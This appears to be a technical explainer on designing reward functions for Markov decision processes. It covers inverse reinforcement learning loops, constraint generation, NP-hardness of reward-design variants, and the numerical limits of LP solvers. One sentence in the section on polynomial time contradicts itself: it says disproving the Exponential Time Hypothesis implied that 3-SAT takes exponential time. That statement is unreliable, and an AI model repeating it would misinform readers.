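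For a single target in a known environment, we can already prove that the problem is solvable in polynomial time using the program with value variables. The ellipsoid argument is more useful when a problem has a fast planner but no short list of inequalities.

### Loops that learn from demonstrations

Researchers used the loop early on to recover rewards from observed behaviour. The third method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* handles an expert whose policy is known only from recorded trajectories. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with each weight between −1 and 1. Simulating a policy gives an estimate of the start value that each feature would produce alone, and the weighted sum of these estimates the policy's start value.

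The method starts with a randomly chosen policy. A linear program finds weights that favour the expert over all the policies found so far, a planner finds the best policy for those weights, and that policy is added to the list. The linear program maximises the sum of the expert's leads over these policies, with each negative lead counted double. A lead of x therefore contributes the smaller of x and 2x, which keeps the program linear.

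Ng and Russell continue until they are satisfied with the reward. The program maximises a sum, so a large lead over one policy can offset a small deficit against another, and the result has no guaranteed margin. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the method as not very practical but an important first step.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with the smallest lead and proved a limit on the number of rounds. Their reward is w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists k features of state s, each between 0 and 1, and w contains the weights. A policy's feature expectations μ are the expected discounted totals of these features, so its start value is w · μ. Each round has two steps:

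1. Find the weights w that maximise t, subject to w · μ_expert ≥ w · μ_j + t for every policy j found so far, with the length of w at most 1.
2. If t is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, run the planner under w and add the new policy to the list.

Step 1 is a quadratic program because it limits the length of w, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and that limit isn't linear. Limiting each weight separately would make step 1 a linear program. Geometrically, step 1 finds the flat boundary that separates the expert's point from the other policies' points by the widest gap, which is the same problem a support vector machine solves.

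A designer constructing a reward wants the margin t to stay positive, but in Abbeel and Ng's loop it shrinks towards 0. This is because they do not exclude the expert's own policy from the planner's choices, so the planner always finds a policy at least as good as the expert's. The loop stops when some mixture of the listed policies has a start value within ε of the expert's under every reward whose weights have absolute values summing to at most 1. That mixture is the result, even if the loop never recovers the true reward.

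The limit on the number of rounds comes from the distance d between the expert's point and the closest mixture found so far. The weights in step 1 point from that mixture towards the expert. Since the planner's new policy does at least as well as the expert under these weights, its point lies at least as far in that direction. The line from the mixture to the new point therefore passes closer to the expert than the old mixture did. All points lie in a cube with sides of length 1/(1−γ), so the new distance is at most

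> d × √k / √(k + (1−γ)²d²).

Repeating this gives a limit of order

> k / ((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1−γ)ε))

rounds. The number of states doesn't appear. The final mixture also needs at most k + 1 policies, however many the loop has found.

The first experiment used a 128 × 128 grid with four actions, a 30% chance that a move fails and goes in a random direction, and γ = 0.99. The grid has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ policies. Its 64 features showed which of 64 square regions the agent was in, and only a few regions had a reward. By the inequality above, guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 after multiplying by 1 − γ would take about 640,000 rounds. Abbeel and Ng plotted only the first 30. They also tested a simpler version, which converged slightly faster. It needs no quadratic solver because it updates the mixture by moving to the point on the new line closest to the expert. With reward features, the loop also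 needed far fewer recorded trajectories to approach the expert's performance than methods that copied the expert's actions.

The second experiment used a driving simulator with 15 features for lanes, driving off the road and the distance to the nearest car. For each of five driving styles, one of the researchers drove for two minutes, the loop ran for 30 rounds, and a person chose one of the resulting policies by inspection. In the "nasty" style, the driver hit other cars whenever possible and spent about 12% of the time in collisions, compared with 13% for the chosen policy, and the weight for collisions was 0.23. In the "nice" style, the driver and the chosen policy both had almost no collisions, and the weight was −0.08. These weights make sense, but the theory doesn't guarantee that, and the policies couldn't be scored directly because the true reward was unknown.

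### How many rivals the loop adds in practice

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) compares constraint generation with a program that uses value variables. In the paper's problem, a robot has to reach a goal while an opponent places sensors, and each possible placement gives a different cost function. The opponent looks for the mixture of cost functions that maximizes the cost of the robot's best path. This is a search over rewards with one comparison per policy.

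One version of their loop adds the robot's best path under the current mixture and stops when the planner returns a path already on the list. A second version also adds sensor placements one at a time, which saves memory when there are many placements. The robot had 16 actions in each cell. The table gives the second version's times on a 1 GHz Pentium III.

| Grid | Sensor placements | Program with value variables | Loop | Rounds |
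|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 × 45 | 32 | 57 s | 1.9 s | 15 |
| 54 × 45 | 328 | 104 s | 8.4 s | 47 |
| 94 × 79 | 136 | 2,835 s | 10.5 s | 30 |
| 135 × 113 | 92 | 8,713 s | 18.3 s | 30 |
| 269 × 226 | 32 | not run | 41.1 s | 15 |

The loop needed only 15 rounds on the largest grid, which has 60,794 cells and about 10⁷³²⁰³ policies. The direct program ran low on memory on the middle grids, which exaggerates the loop's speed advantage there, but the loop was also 12 to 30 times faster on the smallest grid. The loop benefited from a very fast planner, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, but planning still took at least 90% of the running time.

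Needing only a few rounds saves less time when each call to the oracle is slow. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) look for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret (the amount by which it falls short of the best policy) when the reward is known only to lie within certain bounds. Their master program is linear and easy to solve. Finding the most violated constraint is much harder because the oracle has to choose a reward and a rival policy together, which takes a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each state-action pair. They report that the loop needed relatively few constraints, but exact solutions were feasible only for small environments. Letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values made the oracle much faster, with an average error in the final regret well under 10%.

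A year later, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) counted the policies that are optimal for at least one allowed reward. Apart from ties, these are the only policies a planner can return, so their number limits how many rivals the planner can add to the list. The table gives averages over 20 random environments with 64 states.

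| Dimensions of the reward | Policies optimal for some reward | Time to find them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered much less. With a reward built from two attributes, going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11. But when every state-action pair had its own reward, some environments with at most seven states had more than 1,000 such policies.

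Regan and Boutilier use policy improvement to find them all. If the list is incomplete, then under some allowed reward, changing one action in a listed policy gives a higher value than every listed policy. Their algorithm uses a small linear program to search for such a reward, runs the planner with it and adds the resulting policy to the list.

A partial list of policies is often enough. With 256 states and six reward dimensions, 500 policies brought the error in worst-case regret below 2%. *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* presents a later algorithm that also bounds the remaining error at every step. In its tests, the largest error in the optimal value fell to well under 1% of its initial size after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000.

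### Choosing between the loop and a fixed list

For a table with 100 states and 4 actions, and a target that visits every state, the list of neighbours is usually the better choice because it has only 300 inequalities and the solver runs once. The loop would still have to check the same 300 neighbours in its last round.

The loop has an advantage when a few features determine the reward. With k features, the program has only k + 1 unknowns, and by a standard result about linear programs, at most k + 1 of its inequalities are enough to determine the best margin. These inequalities aren't known in advance, so the loop may add others too. A program with value variables still grows with the number of states, and on Abbeel and Ng's grid it needs 16,384 value variables and 65,536 inequalities.

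The loop also suits a planner that the designer can run but not inspect, such as commercial routing software or a learning algorithm attached to a simulator. Value variables require the transition probabilities, whereas the loop needs only policies and their feature totals, which a simulator can estimate. However, each round requires at least one planning run, and checking a strict margin can take many more if the target leaves some states unvisited.

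## What polynomial time means here, and which variants stay hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of its input. Abel and colleagues prove that a designer can construct a suitable reward function, or establish that none exists, in polynomial time. Their theorem covers acceptable sets, orders of policies and orders of trajectories. The strength of this guarantee depends on what the input contains.

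### The length of the list

The input describes the environment with up to |S|²|A| transition probabilities, a discount factor and a start state. It also gives the task as an explicit list of policies or trajectories, and the running time is polynomial in the length of that list.

The list can itself be exponentially long. If a designer ranks every policy in the textbook grid, solving the program would take about 2,300 years at a billion steps per second, by the earlier N³ estimate. A list of trajectories can be even longer. With 4 states and 3 actions, there can be about 6 × 10³¹ thirty-step trajectories from the start state.

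For a single target policy, the list has one entry, so the running time is polynomial in |S| and |A|. Some large acceptable sets, such as the product sets described earlier, also have short programs, but other sets can be described briefly and still require a long computation.

Suppose a logical formula describes the acceptable set, every policy visits every state, and actions do not affect transitions. Let each of n states stand for a variable of a formula F, with action b meaning "true" and action a meaning "false". Add two more states, y and z, and accept every policy except those that make F true and choose b in both y and z.

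- If no assignment makes F true, every policy is acceptable, and the all-zero reward works.
- If some assignment makes F true, consider the policies that use it. Choosing b only in y is acceptable, and so is choosing b only in z, but choosing b in both is not. The set is therefore not a product, and no reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal.

Deciding whether a suitable reward exists thus also decides whether F can be true, which is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-hard problem. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

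Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists. This question, known as P versus NP, was still open in late November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic proved a related algebraic conjecture, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes. However, an NP-hard problem does not necessarily require exponential time. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which implied that satisfiability with three variables per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables.

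### The length of the numbers

Input length also includes the digits of the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the ellipsoid method for linear programming is only weakly polynomial. More digits make each arithmetic operation slower and also raise the limit on the number of operations. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of operations depends only on the number of unknowns and constraints, and the intermediate numbers must stay reasonably short.

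Even weakly polynomial time is a useful guarantee when γ is close to 1. A discount factor of 1 − 2⁻³⁰ takes only about 30 binary digits to write, but rewards a billion steps ahead still matter. Value iteration may then need billions of rounds, because the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ). The bound on linear programming's running time is instead polynomial in the number of digits.

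For four decades, researchers had strongly polynomial algorithms only for special classes of linear programs. Megiddo's 1983 algorithm finds feasible solutions when each inequality contains at most two unknowns, and Tardos's 1985 algorithm finds minimum-cost flows in networks. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* still described the general case as an outstanding open question. The mathematician Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI answered it on 24 November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm for all linear programs.

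The result carries over to reward construction because computing occupancy vectors means solving linear equations, which Gaussian elimination does in strongly polynomial time. The number of arithmetic operations needed to compute a reward from the transition table can therefore depend only on |S|, |A| and the length of the list.

Not every standard method is polynomial. On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a polynomial number of edges is always enough to get from one corner of a polytope to another. The textbook simplex method moves along those edges, so it cannot be polynomial in the worst case. Huiberts expects little practical effect, since the smallest counterexample has about 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions and real solvers don't follow the textbook version closely.

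### Rewards with only two values

The theorem by Abel and colleagues assumes that a reward can be any number, but a designer might prefer a simpler signal, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Two values are enough for a single target policy if the reward can depend on the action, since the indicator reward has only two values. For an order of policies, Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether a two-valued reward exists is NP-hard when rewards depend on the state the agent enters.

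The proof translates a logic puzzle, monotone 3-SAT, into a reward problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause requires either that at least one of three variables is true or that at least one of three variables is false.

In the corresponding environment, the agent makes one choice in the start state and then moves at random to a state where the episode ends. A policy is therefore just an action, and its value is the average reward of the states it may lead to. The order of policies forces the rewards to represent an assignment:

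1. Create two final states, "low" and "high", with one action leading to each. Require the action for "low" to be worth less than the action for "high". Since the only rewards are 0 and 1, "low" must have reward 0 and "high" must have reward 1.
2. For each variable p, create a state "p true" and a state "p false", and an action that leads to either with probability 1/2. Require its value to be strictly between those of "low" and "high". Exactly one of the two states must then have reward 1.
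3. For each clause, create an action that leads to its three states with equal probability. Require it to be worth more than "low". At least one of the three states must then have reward 1, which means that the assignment satisfies the clause.

For example, suppose that at least one of p, q and r must be true and at least one must be false. Making only p true solves the puzzle:

| Action | May lead to | Required value | Value |
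|---|---|---|---|
| Low | low | less than "high" | 0 |
| High | high | – | 1 |
| Variable p | p true, p false | between "low" and "high" | 1/2 |
| Variable q | q true, q false | between "low" and "high" | 1/2 |
| Variable r | r true, r false | between "low" and "high" | 1/2 |
| Clause 1 | p true, q true, r true | more than "low" | 1/3 |
| Clause 2 | p false, q false, r false | more than "low" | 2/3 |

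Translating a puzzle with n variables and m clauses produces 2n + 2 final states, n + m + 2 actions and 2n + m + 1 comparisons. These counts grow linearly with n and m, so a fast algorithm for two-valued rewards would also solve the puzzle quickly.

Step 3 of the printed proof contains a mistake, which the rule in step 3 above corrects. For clauses such as clause 2, the proof requires the action to be worth less than "high" instead of more than "low". That only forces one of the three "false" states to have reward 0, so at least one variable must be true. Making every variable true would then satisfy every requirement in any puzzle.

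If rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, the same comparisons are easy to satisfy. A reward of 0 for "low", 1 for "high" and 1/2 for every other final state makes every variable and clause action worth 1/2. This meets all the requirements but gives no information about the puzzle. The linear program can return such a reward, and rounding it to 0 and 1 is as hard as solving the puzzle.

Allowing a third value of 1/2 would make these particular comparisons easy, but not the general problem. The proof extends to any fixed list of k values by adding k final states whose values must strictly increase, which forces them to take the k values in order. If k is more than 2, each "true" or "false" state must also be worth less than the third-lowest value. The two lowest values can then replace 0 and 1 in the original argument.

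### Accepting any one of many policies

The other hard variant does allow arbitrary rewards. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, the designer seeks the smallest change to an existing reward that makes admissible every policy whose value is within ε of the optimum. A policy is admissible if it uses only allowed actions in the states it visits. It doesn't matter which admissible policy is optimal.

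This freedom makes the set of valid reward functions nonconvex. Consider a single state with actions a, b and c, where c is inadmissible. With γ = 1/2, the start value of always taking one action is twice its reward. A margin of 2 therefore requires the larger of R(a) and R(b) to exceed R(c) by at least 1. The rewards (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) both work, but their average (1/2, 1/2, 0) does not.

Requiring both a and b to beat c would give two linear inequalities, and the average of any two solutions would also satisfy them. In general, requiring all of a set of policies to win gives an intersection of linear conditions, which a linear program can handle. If only one of them has to win, the feasible rewards form a union of regions, one for each admissible policy, and the reward with the lowest objective value may lie in any of them.

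The search is easy in the case described earlier, where actions do not affect transitions. It becomes hard when actions in different states lead to the same later states, so that one change to the reward can help in several places.

The paper proves that even an approximate answer is hard. For any p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems with a minimum cost of at most some number ξ from problems with a minimum cost above

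> ξ × √((|S||A|)^(1−p)).

Therefore, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within this factor of the minimum. With a million state-action pairs and p = 0.1, the factor is about 500. The result holds for any fixed ε > 0 and γ strictly between 0 and 1.

The proof uses a puzzle called exact cover by 3-sets. It has 3k elements and a list of triples, and asks whether k of the triples contain every element exactly once. The corresponding environment works as follows:

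- The start state leads at random to a state for one of the elements or to a checking state.
- In an element's state, the agent may go to the state of any triple that contains the element. It can also take an inadmissible action that earns nothing. The existing rewards leave the admissible actions slightly short of the required lead. Raising the reward in a triple's state by 1 makes up the shortfall for all three of its elements.
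- In the checking state, the admissible action earns a fixed amount, and the inadmissible action leads to a randomly chosen triple. The admissible action has a large enough lead if the rewards of the triples add up to k, but not if they add up to k + 1.

If an exact cover exists, the designer raises the rewards of its k triples by 1 each. The cost, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes, is then √k. If no exact cover exists, covering every element takes at least k + 1 triples, which violates the condition in the checking state, so the designer has to change rewards elsewhere. The environment contains many copies of everything except the triples' states, and each copy needs its own change, so enough copies make the cost as large as the theorem requires.

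The printed construction has a loophole, because the designer can also lower rewards. Suppose there are six elements and the triples are {1,2,3}, {3,4,5}, {1,5,6} and {2,4,6}. No two triples are disjoint, so there is no exact cover. Raising the rewards for the first three triples by 1 covers every element, and lowering the reward for the fourth by 1 brings the total back to k = 2. These changes meet all the conditions at a cost of 2, however many copies there are.

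Letting the agent stop and collect 0 on the way from the checking state to each triple closes the loophole. The agent will then avoid any triple with a negative reward, so lowering that reward no longer helps the designer. The original argument works once each copy includes these extra states and the constants are adjusted.

### A local search and its results

The full problem in the paper also counts the agent's score under the original reward. The designer minimises the cost of changing the reward minus λ times this score, where λ sets the importance of performance. Scores are start values multiplied by 1 − γ.

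The paper simplifies this by choosing one admissible policy and forcing the agent to follow it in the states that policy visits. For a fixed policy, the convex program described earlier for targets with unvisited states gives an approximate answer. Choosing the policy remains hard. The simplification can also raise the objective by up to (ε/μ) × √(|S||A|), where μ is the smallest positive share of discounted time that any policy spends in a state it visits. With 400 state-action pairs, ε = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, this bound is 200, which is too loose to be very useful.

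The local search chooses a policy in four steps:

1. Start with the admissible policy that has the highest original score, and compute the cost of forcing it.
2. Go through the states it visits, beginning where its action falls furthest short of the best action under the original reward.
3. In each state, ban the current action, find the best remaining admissible policy and compute the cost of forcing that one.
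4. If the objective improves, keep the new policy and the ban, and return to step 2. Stop when no state offers an improvement.

Each accepted change permanently bans an action, so the search accepts at most |S| × (|A| − 1) changes and makes at most |S| attempts before each one. It therefore takes polynomial time. The search never does worse than its starting policy, but it may stop far from the best one.

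The tests used three small navigation problems with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1. One baseline forced the best admissible policy, which is also where the search starts. Another, QGreedy, chose the admissible policy with the smallest worst-case gap between its action and the best action across the states it visits. Lower objective values are better.

| Environment | Best admissible policy | QGreedy | Local search |
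|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Action hacking | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass and mud | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the cliff environment, the agent must avoid the cells along the edge. The search kept its starting policy, a longer and safer path to the goal, while QGreedy's policy moved back and forth between two cells. In the action-hacking environment, the agent must not take the action that leads to a goal worth 50. The search chose a goal worth 5 because forcing the agent towards a goal worth 10 would have given a worse objective value. In the third environment, the agent earns 10 for each step on grass that the designer wants to protect. The best admissible policy went around the grass to the same goal, but sending the agent to a different goal gave a better objective value.

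Forcing the unrestricted optimal policy gave even lower values (0.27, −2.04 and −9.54), but that policy is inadmissible in all three environments. The comparison does not include the true minimum, so the results show an improvement over simple choices but not how much more improvement is possible.

### When the agent cannot see the state

So far the agent has always known which state it is in. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, study agents that receive only an observation, such as whether a wall is nearby. Such an agent can combine its past actions and observations into a belief, a probability for each possible state.

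A controller with a finite set of nodes represents the expert's policy. Each node specifies an action and, for each possible observation, the next node. The controller's value is still linear in the reward, so comparing two controllers gives a linear inequality. But a rival controller can have any number of nodes, and a full comparison has to cover every belief, so the complete list of inequalities is infinite.

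Choi and Kim instead compare the expert's controller with one-step changes to it, at a sample of beliefs that the expert can reach. Even this list can be exponential. At each node, a change selects one of |A| actions and a next node for each of |Z| observations. With |N| nodes, that makes

> |N| × |A| × |N|^|Z|

changes. Two nodes, two actions and two observations give 2 × 2 × 2² = 16.

The first reduction uses the fact that the value of a change at a given belief does not depend on the node where it starts. We therefore only need to compare the existing nodes with |A| × |N|^|Z| new ones, one for each combination of an action and a next node for each observation. The small example has 8 such new nodes. This removes the factor |N| from the number of policies to evaluate but leaves the exponent |Z|.

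The second reduction removes most of the exponential part by changing the next node for only one observation at a time. At a fixed belief, the value of a node is its immediate reward plus a separate term for each observation. If changing several next nodes raises the total, at least one of those changes must raise it on its own. This is the same idea as testing one-state changes to a policy. Choi and Kim derive the reduction from the witness theorem, an existing result about planning with partial observation. The reduction leaves at most |N|²|Z| new nodes for the actions that the controller uses, or 4 in the small example, not counting changes that have no effect.

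| Problem | Nodes | Actions | Observations | One-step changes | After first reduction | After second reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 5 | 3 | 2 | 375 | 75 | 39 |
| One-dimensional maze | 3 | 2 | 2 | 54 | 18 | 12 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 1,044 |
| Heaven/Hell | 18 | 4 | 11 | 4.63 × 10¹⁵ | 2.57 × 10¹⁴ | 3,260 |
| Rock Sample | 16 | 8 | 2 | 32,768 | 2,048 | 634 |

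Heaven/Hell, in which the agent has to find out which of two places is heaven, could be solved only with the second reduction, and took 6.2 seconds. On the 5 × 5 grid, the first reduction cut the time from 78 seconds to 3, and the second cut it to 1.5.

The second reduction needs an existing node to modify, so it doesn't work for actions the controller never uses. For each of those, Choi and Kim still list all |N|^|Z| combinations. On the 5 × 5 grid, two unused actions account for 1,024 of the 1,044 new nodes.

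Adding unknowns to the linear program can remove this remaining exponential part. The program has one new unknown for each combination of sampled belief, action and observation, and it must be at least as large as the contribution from continuing at any of the |N| nodes. The expert's value must then be at least the immediate reward plus the sum of these unknowns over all observations. In Heaven/Hell, with 19 sampled beliefs, this takes 836 new unknowns and about 15,000 inequalities, and covers every combination of next nodes.

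A short list of conditions still cannot guarantee that the expert's controller is optimal, and Choi and Kim describe theirs as necessary but not sufficient. The conditions cover only the sampled beliefs and use only the nodes in that controller, although a better controller might need others. In all five problems, the expert's controller earned as much under the recovered reward as the best policy an approximate planner found. In Rock Sample, however, the planner's policy earned 13.42 less than the expert's under the true reward.

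## Solving the program when there are many states

A program of polynomial size can still be too large for a computer's memory. Suppose an environment has 10,000 states and 4 actions, each action can lead to three different states, and the target policy visits every state. A program with one inequality for each rival policy would have about 4 × 10⁶⁰²⁰ inequalities. The polynomial-size programs have only 30,000 or 40,000, but some of them take over a thousand times as much memory as others.

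### The size of each formulation

Solvers store only the nonzero coefficients. The number of nonzero coefficients largely determines how much memory a program uses and how long each solver step takes.

| Formulation | Unknowns | Rows | Non-zero entries | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with neighbours | 40,001 | 30,000 | up to 3 × 10⁸ | 30,001 occupancy vectors |
| One-action test without V | 40,001 | 30,000 | up to 3 × 10⁸ | one matrix inverse |
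| Value variables, margin in each state | 50,001 | 40,000 | 2.3 × 10⁵ | none |
| Value variables, margin in start value | 50,001 | 40,000 | 2.3 × 10⁵ | one matrix inverse |

A comparison with a neighbour contains the reward of every pair that either policy uses, up to 10,001 rewards. At 12 bytes per entry (8 for the number and 4 for its position), the 30,000 comparisons take up 3.6 gigabytes. A row with value variables contains one reward, the values of the current state and three possible next states, and, for a wrong action, the margin. All 40,000 rows fit in 3 megabytes.

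If a few features determine the reward, eliminating V is worthwhile again. With ten features, each comparison with a neighbour contains ten weights and the margin, so the program has 330,000 non-zero entries. It has 11 unknowns, while the version with value variables still has 10,011.

A program built from recorded data can also contain an exponentially long list. Kim and colleagues loosen the flow constraints using a set of vectors, which they mention could be all 2^|S| vectors with entries of 1 or −1. The matching program with value variables then has one unknown per vector. If every vector has the same tolerance, these unknowns affect the program only through their sum and the state values V(s) they produce. For given state values, the smallest possible sum is the largest |V(s)| over all states. One extra unknown, constrained to be at least as large as every V(s) and every −V(s), can therefore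 replace them all.

### Computing every neighbour's visits from one inverse

One matrix inverse is enough to compute all 30,001 occupancy vectors, because each neighbour's transition matrix differs from the target's in only one row. Solving a separate system of equations for each vector would take about 350 days at the speed assumed earlier, a billion steps per second.

Let N be the inverse (I − γP_target)^(-1), whose entry N(s′,s) is the discounted number of visits the target makes to s when it begins in s′. The target's visits n from the start state are one row of N. Now take the neighbour that uses action a in state s. Let d be the list of next-state probabilities after a minus the list after the target's action. Each visit to s redirects the agent by d, and the effect on later visits is γ times dN, the sum of the rows of N weighted by d. The neighbour's visits are therefore

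> n′ = n + γ n′(s) × dN.

The factor n′(s) appears because the neighbour makes the same change every time it returns to s. The equation for state s alone gives

> n′(s) = n(s) / (1 − γ(dN)(s)).

This is the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result about rank-one updates, the simplest kind of change to a matrix.

In the two-state example with target bb, the rows of N are (1, 1) and (0, 2), and n = (1, 1). The neighbour ba goes from y to x instead of staying in y, so d = (1, −1) and dN = (1, 1) − (0, 2) = (1, −1). The formula gives n′(y) = 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, so n′ = (1, 1) + (1/2)(2/3)(1, −1) = (4/3, 2/3), as before.

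Computing the inverse N for 10,000 states takes about 17 minutes, and storing it takes 800 megabytes. Finding dN for a neighbour then requires combining at most six rows of N, which takes about two seconds for all 30,000 neighbours. A designer can instead factorise I − γP_target into two triangular matrices, which often take much less memory than N when each action leads to only a few states. Finding dN from these factors takes at most about 10⁸ steps per neighbour, or 50 minutes in total.

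The number n′(s) is the m(s,a) that the program with value variables needs for its gaps of ε/m(s,a).

### Margins smaller than the solver's tolerance

The default tolerance for violating an inequality is 10⁻⁶ in Gurobi, a commercial solver, and 10⁻⁷ in HiGHS, an open-source one (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026, *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*). A margin in start value can easily be smaller than these tolerances.

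Suppose γ is 0.9 and the target first reaches some state after 200 steps. A neighbour that takes a wrong action there earns the same rewards as the target until then. With rewards between −1 and 1, their later rewards differ by at most 2/(1−γ) = 20 in total, and discounting multiplies this by 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. No reward function can put the target more than 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ ahead of this neighbour, so the program's best margin is no larger than that.

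The solver may then report a margin of 0, and the designer may wrongly conclude that no reward works. The solver may also return a reward under which the wrong action is better by the full 20, because that reward violates the comparison by only 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. A state that the target reaches early but very rarely causes the same problem.

The program can avoid this by requiring every wrong action in each state to lose at least a margin δ, because the state's distance from the start then no longer matters. A reward of 1 for the target's actions and −1 for all others gives a loss of exactly 2 in every state of any environment, so the best δ is at least 2, which is two million times Gurobi's default tolerance. The target's start value is still only slightly higher than the neighbour's, but discounting causes this and no reward can change it. Requiring gaps of ε/m(s,a) would bring the problem back,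 because 1/m(s,a) is more than 10⁸ for this state.

How the program expresses the target's value also matters. The single equation V(start) = ρ^target · R barely depends on a state 200 steps away. A solver can set V in that state well above what the target earns there and still satisfy the equation within its tolerance, so it can accept a reward that favours a wrong action. The version with one equation for each visited state avoids this problem.

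### Discount factors close to 1

Small errors also add up over time. Suppose the solver's answer satisfies every equation and inequality to within τ. An error of τ in each state accumulates like a reward of τ per step, so the computed state values can be off by τ/(1−γ). The loss from a wrong action depends on the value of the current state and the discounted value of the next one, and its own inequality can be off by another τ. The total error is at most

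> τ + (1 + γ)τ/(1−γ) = 2τ/(1−γ).

The target is certainly optimal if δ is larger than this. With τ = 10⁻⁶, a δ of 0.0002 is enough when γ = 0.99, but when γ = 0.999999 the required δ is 2, the full margin of the indicator reward. *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) similarly warns that when linear programs are used for planning, a small error in the program can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the policy.

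Hartmanns and colleagues built an environment without discounting that makes such errors visible. Two chains of n states lead away from the start, one to a good end and one to a bad end. In each state the agent can try to move one step along the chain, with a 50% chance of returning to the start instead, or jump to one of the two ends with equal probability. The best policy reaches the good end with probability 2/3. For long chains, all nine solvers tested with rounded arithmetic returned about 1/2, the result of jumping immediately. Gurobi's answers were right up to n = 18 with its default tolerance and up to n = 28 with the strictest one, 10⁻⁹. Making the tolerance ten times stricter allowed three or four more states, because the chance of walking to the end of the chain without being sent back halves with each state and so falls tenfold about every 3.3 states. This means no tolerance is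 safe for every environment.

The same researchers also varied the tolerance on 80 benchmark problems, many of them from case studies. With a tolerance of 10⁻³, Gurobi returned nine wrong answers and HiGHS eight. With 10⁻⁹, neither returned any, and the total running time, including runs that hit the time limit, rose by only 8% for Gurobi and 12% for HiGHS.

### Tied solutions and checking the answer

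Often only a few comparisons limit the best margin, and many reward functions attain it. In the two-state example with target ba, any R(x,a) from −1 to 0 was equally good. In a large program, thousands of individual rewards may be free to vary like this. The simplex method returns a corner of the set of best solutions, while an interior-point method without a final clean-up step returns a point near the middle. Two solvers can therefore return very different reward functions that are both correct.

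The designer can use a second program to choose among the solutions. This program fixes the margin slightly below its best value, so that rounding doesn't make it infeasible, and minimises some other quantity, such as the total change to an existing reward. Minimising the sum of squared rewards always leaves exactly one solution, but makes the program quadratic.

Whichever reward the solver returns, the designer can check it without trusting the solver:

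1. Treat the returned rewards and the transition probabilities as exact fractions. Every number a computer stores in the usual format is one.
2. Solve the equations for the target's state values in exact arithmetic.
3. Compute the advantage of every wrong action. If all of them are negative, the target is the only policy that is optimal from every state.

If the target leaves some states unvisited, step 2 must also find the optimal values of those states, for example by exact policy iteration. Policy iteration with approximate values is unsafe because it can stop at a suboptimal policy. In an example from Hartmanns and colleagues, it stops at a policy worth 0.1 although the best is worth 0.5. The better action improves the value so little per attempt that the approximation hides the improvement, but the agent can repeat the attempt until it succeeds.

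Exact arithmetic is slow because the fractions grow long. In the same study, exact policy iteration solved 27 of the 80 benchmarks within 15 minutes each. It solved 50 when the software first split the environment into groups of states that can all reach one another and handled the groups separately. A faster check solves the target's equations in ordinary arithmetic, measures how far the result is from satisfying them, and uses this error as τ in the bound above. The error is usually far smaller than the tolerance of a linear programming solver.

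### Simplex, interior-point and first-order solvers

When the reward is known, each step of the simplex method changes the policy in one state, as *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) notes. Littman and colleagues point out that improving one state at a time can take exponentially many rounds. The order of the changes matters, however. *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2017) cites a proof by Ye that the simplex method needs at most on the order of

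> (|S|²|A| / (1−γ)) × log(|S| / (1−γ))

steps for planning. This bound does not cover programs in which the reward is unknown too. For reward construction, the main attraction of the simplex method is that it can continue from its previous solution after the designer adds a row, which suits constraint generation.

Interior-point methods, also called barrier methods, move through the inside of the allowed region and usually need a few dozen rounds. Each round factorises a matrix whose nonzero entries link constraints that share an unknown, or unknowns that share a constraint. In the list of neighbours, nearly all of them are linked, so the 30,000-row matrix has hardly any zeros. Factorising it takes about 9 × 10¹² steps, or two and a half hours per round at a billion steps per second. With value variables, each reward appears in only one constraint apart from its bounds, so the solver can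 eliminate the rewards with little computation, leaving a matrix with one row per state. On a grid, this matrix stays mostly zeros during factorisation. It can fill up if transitions lead all over the environment, but even then a round takes about five minutes.

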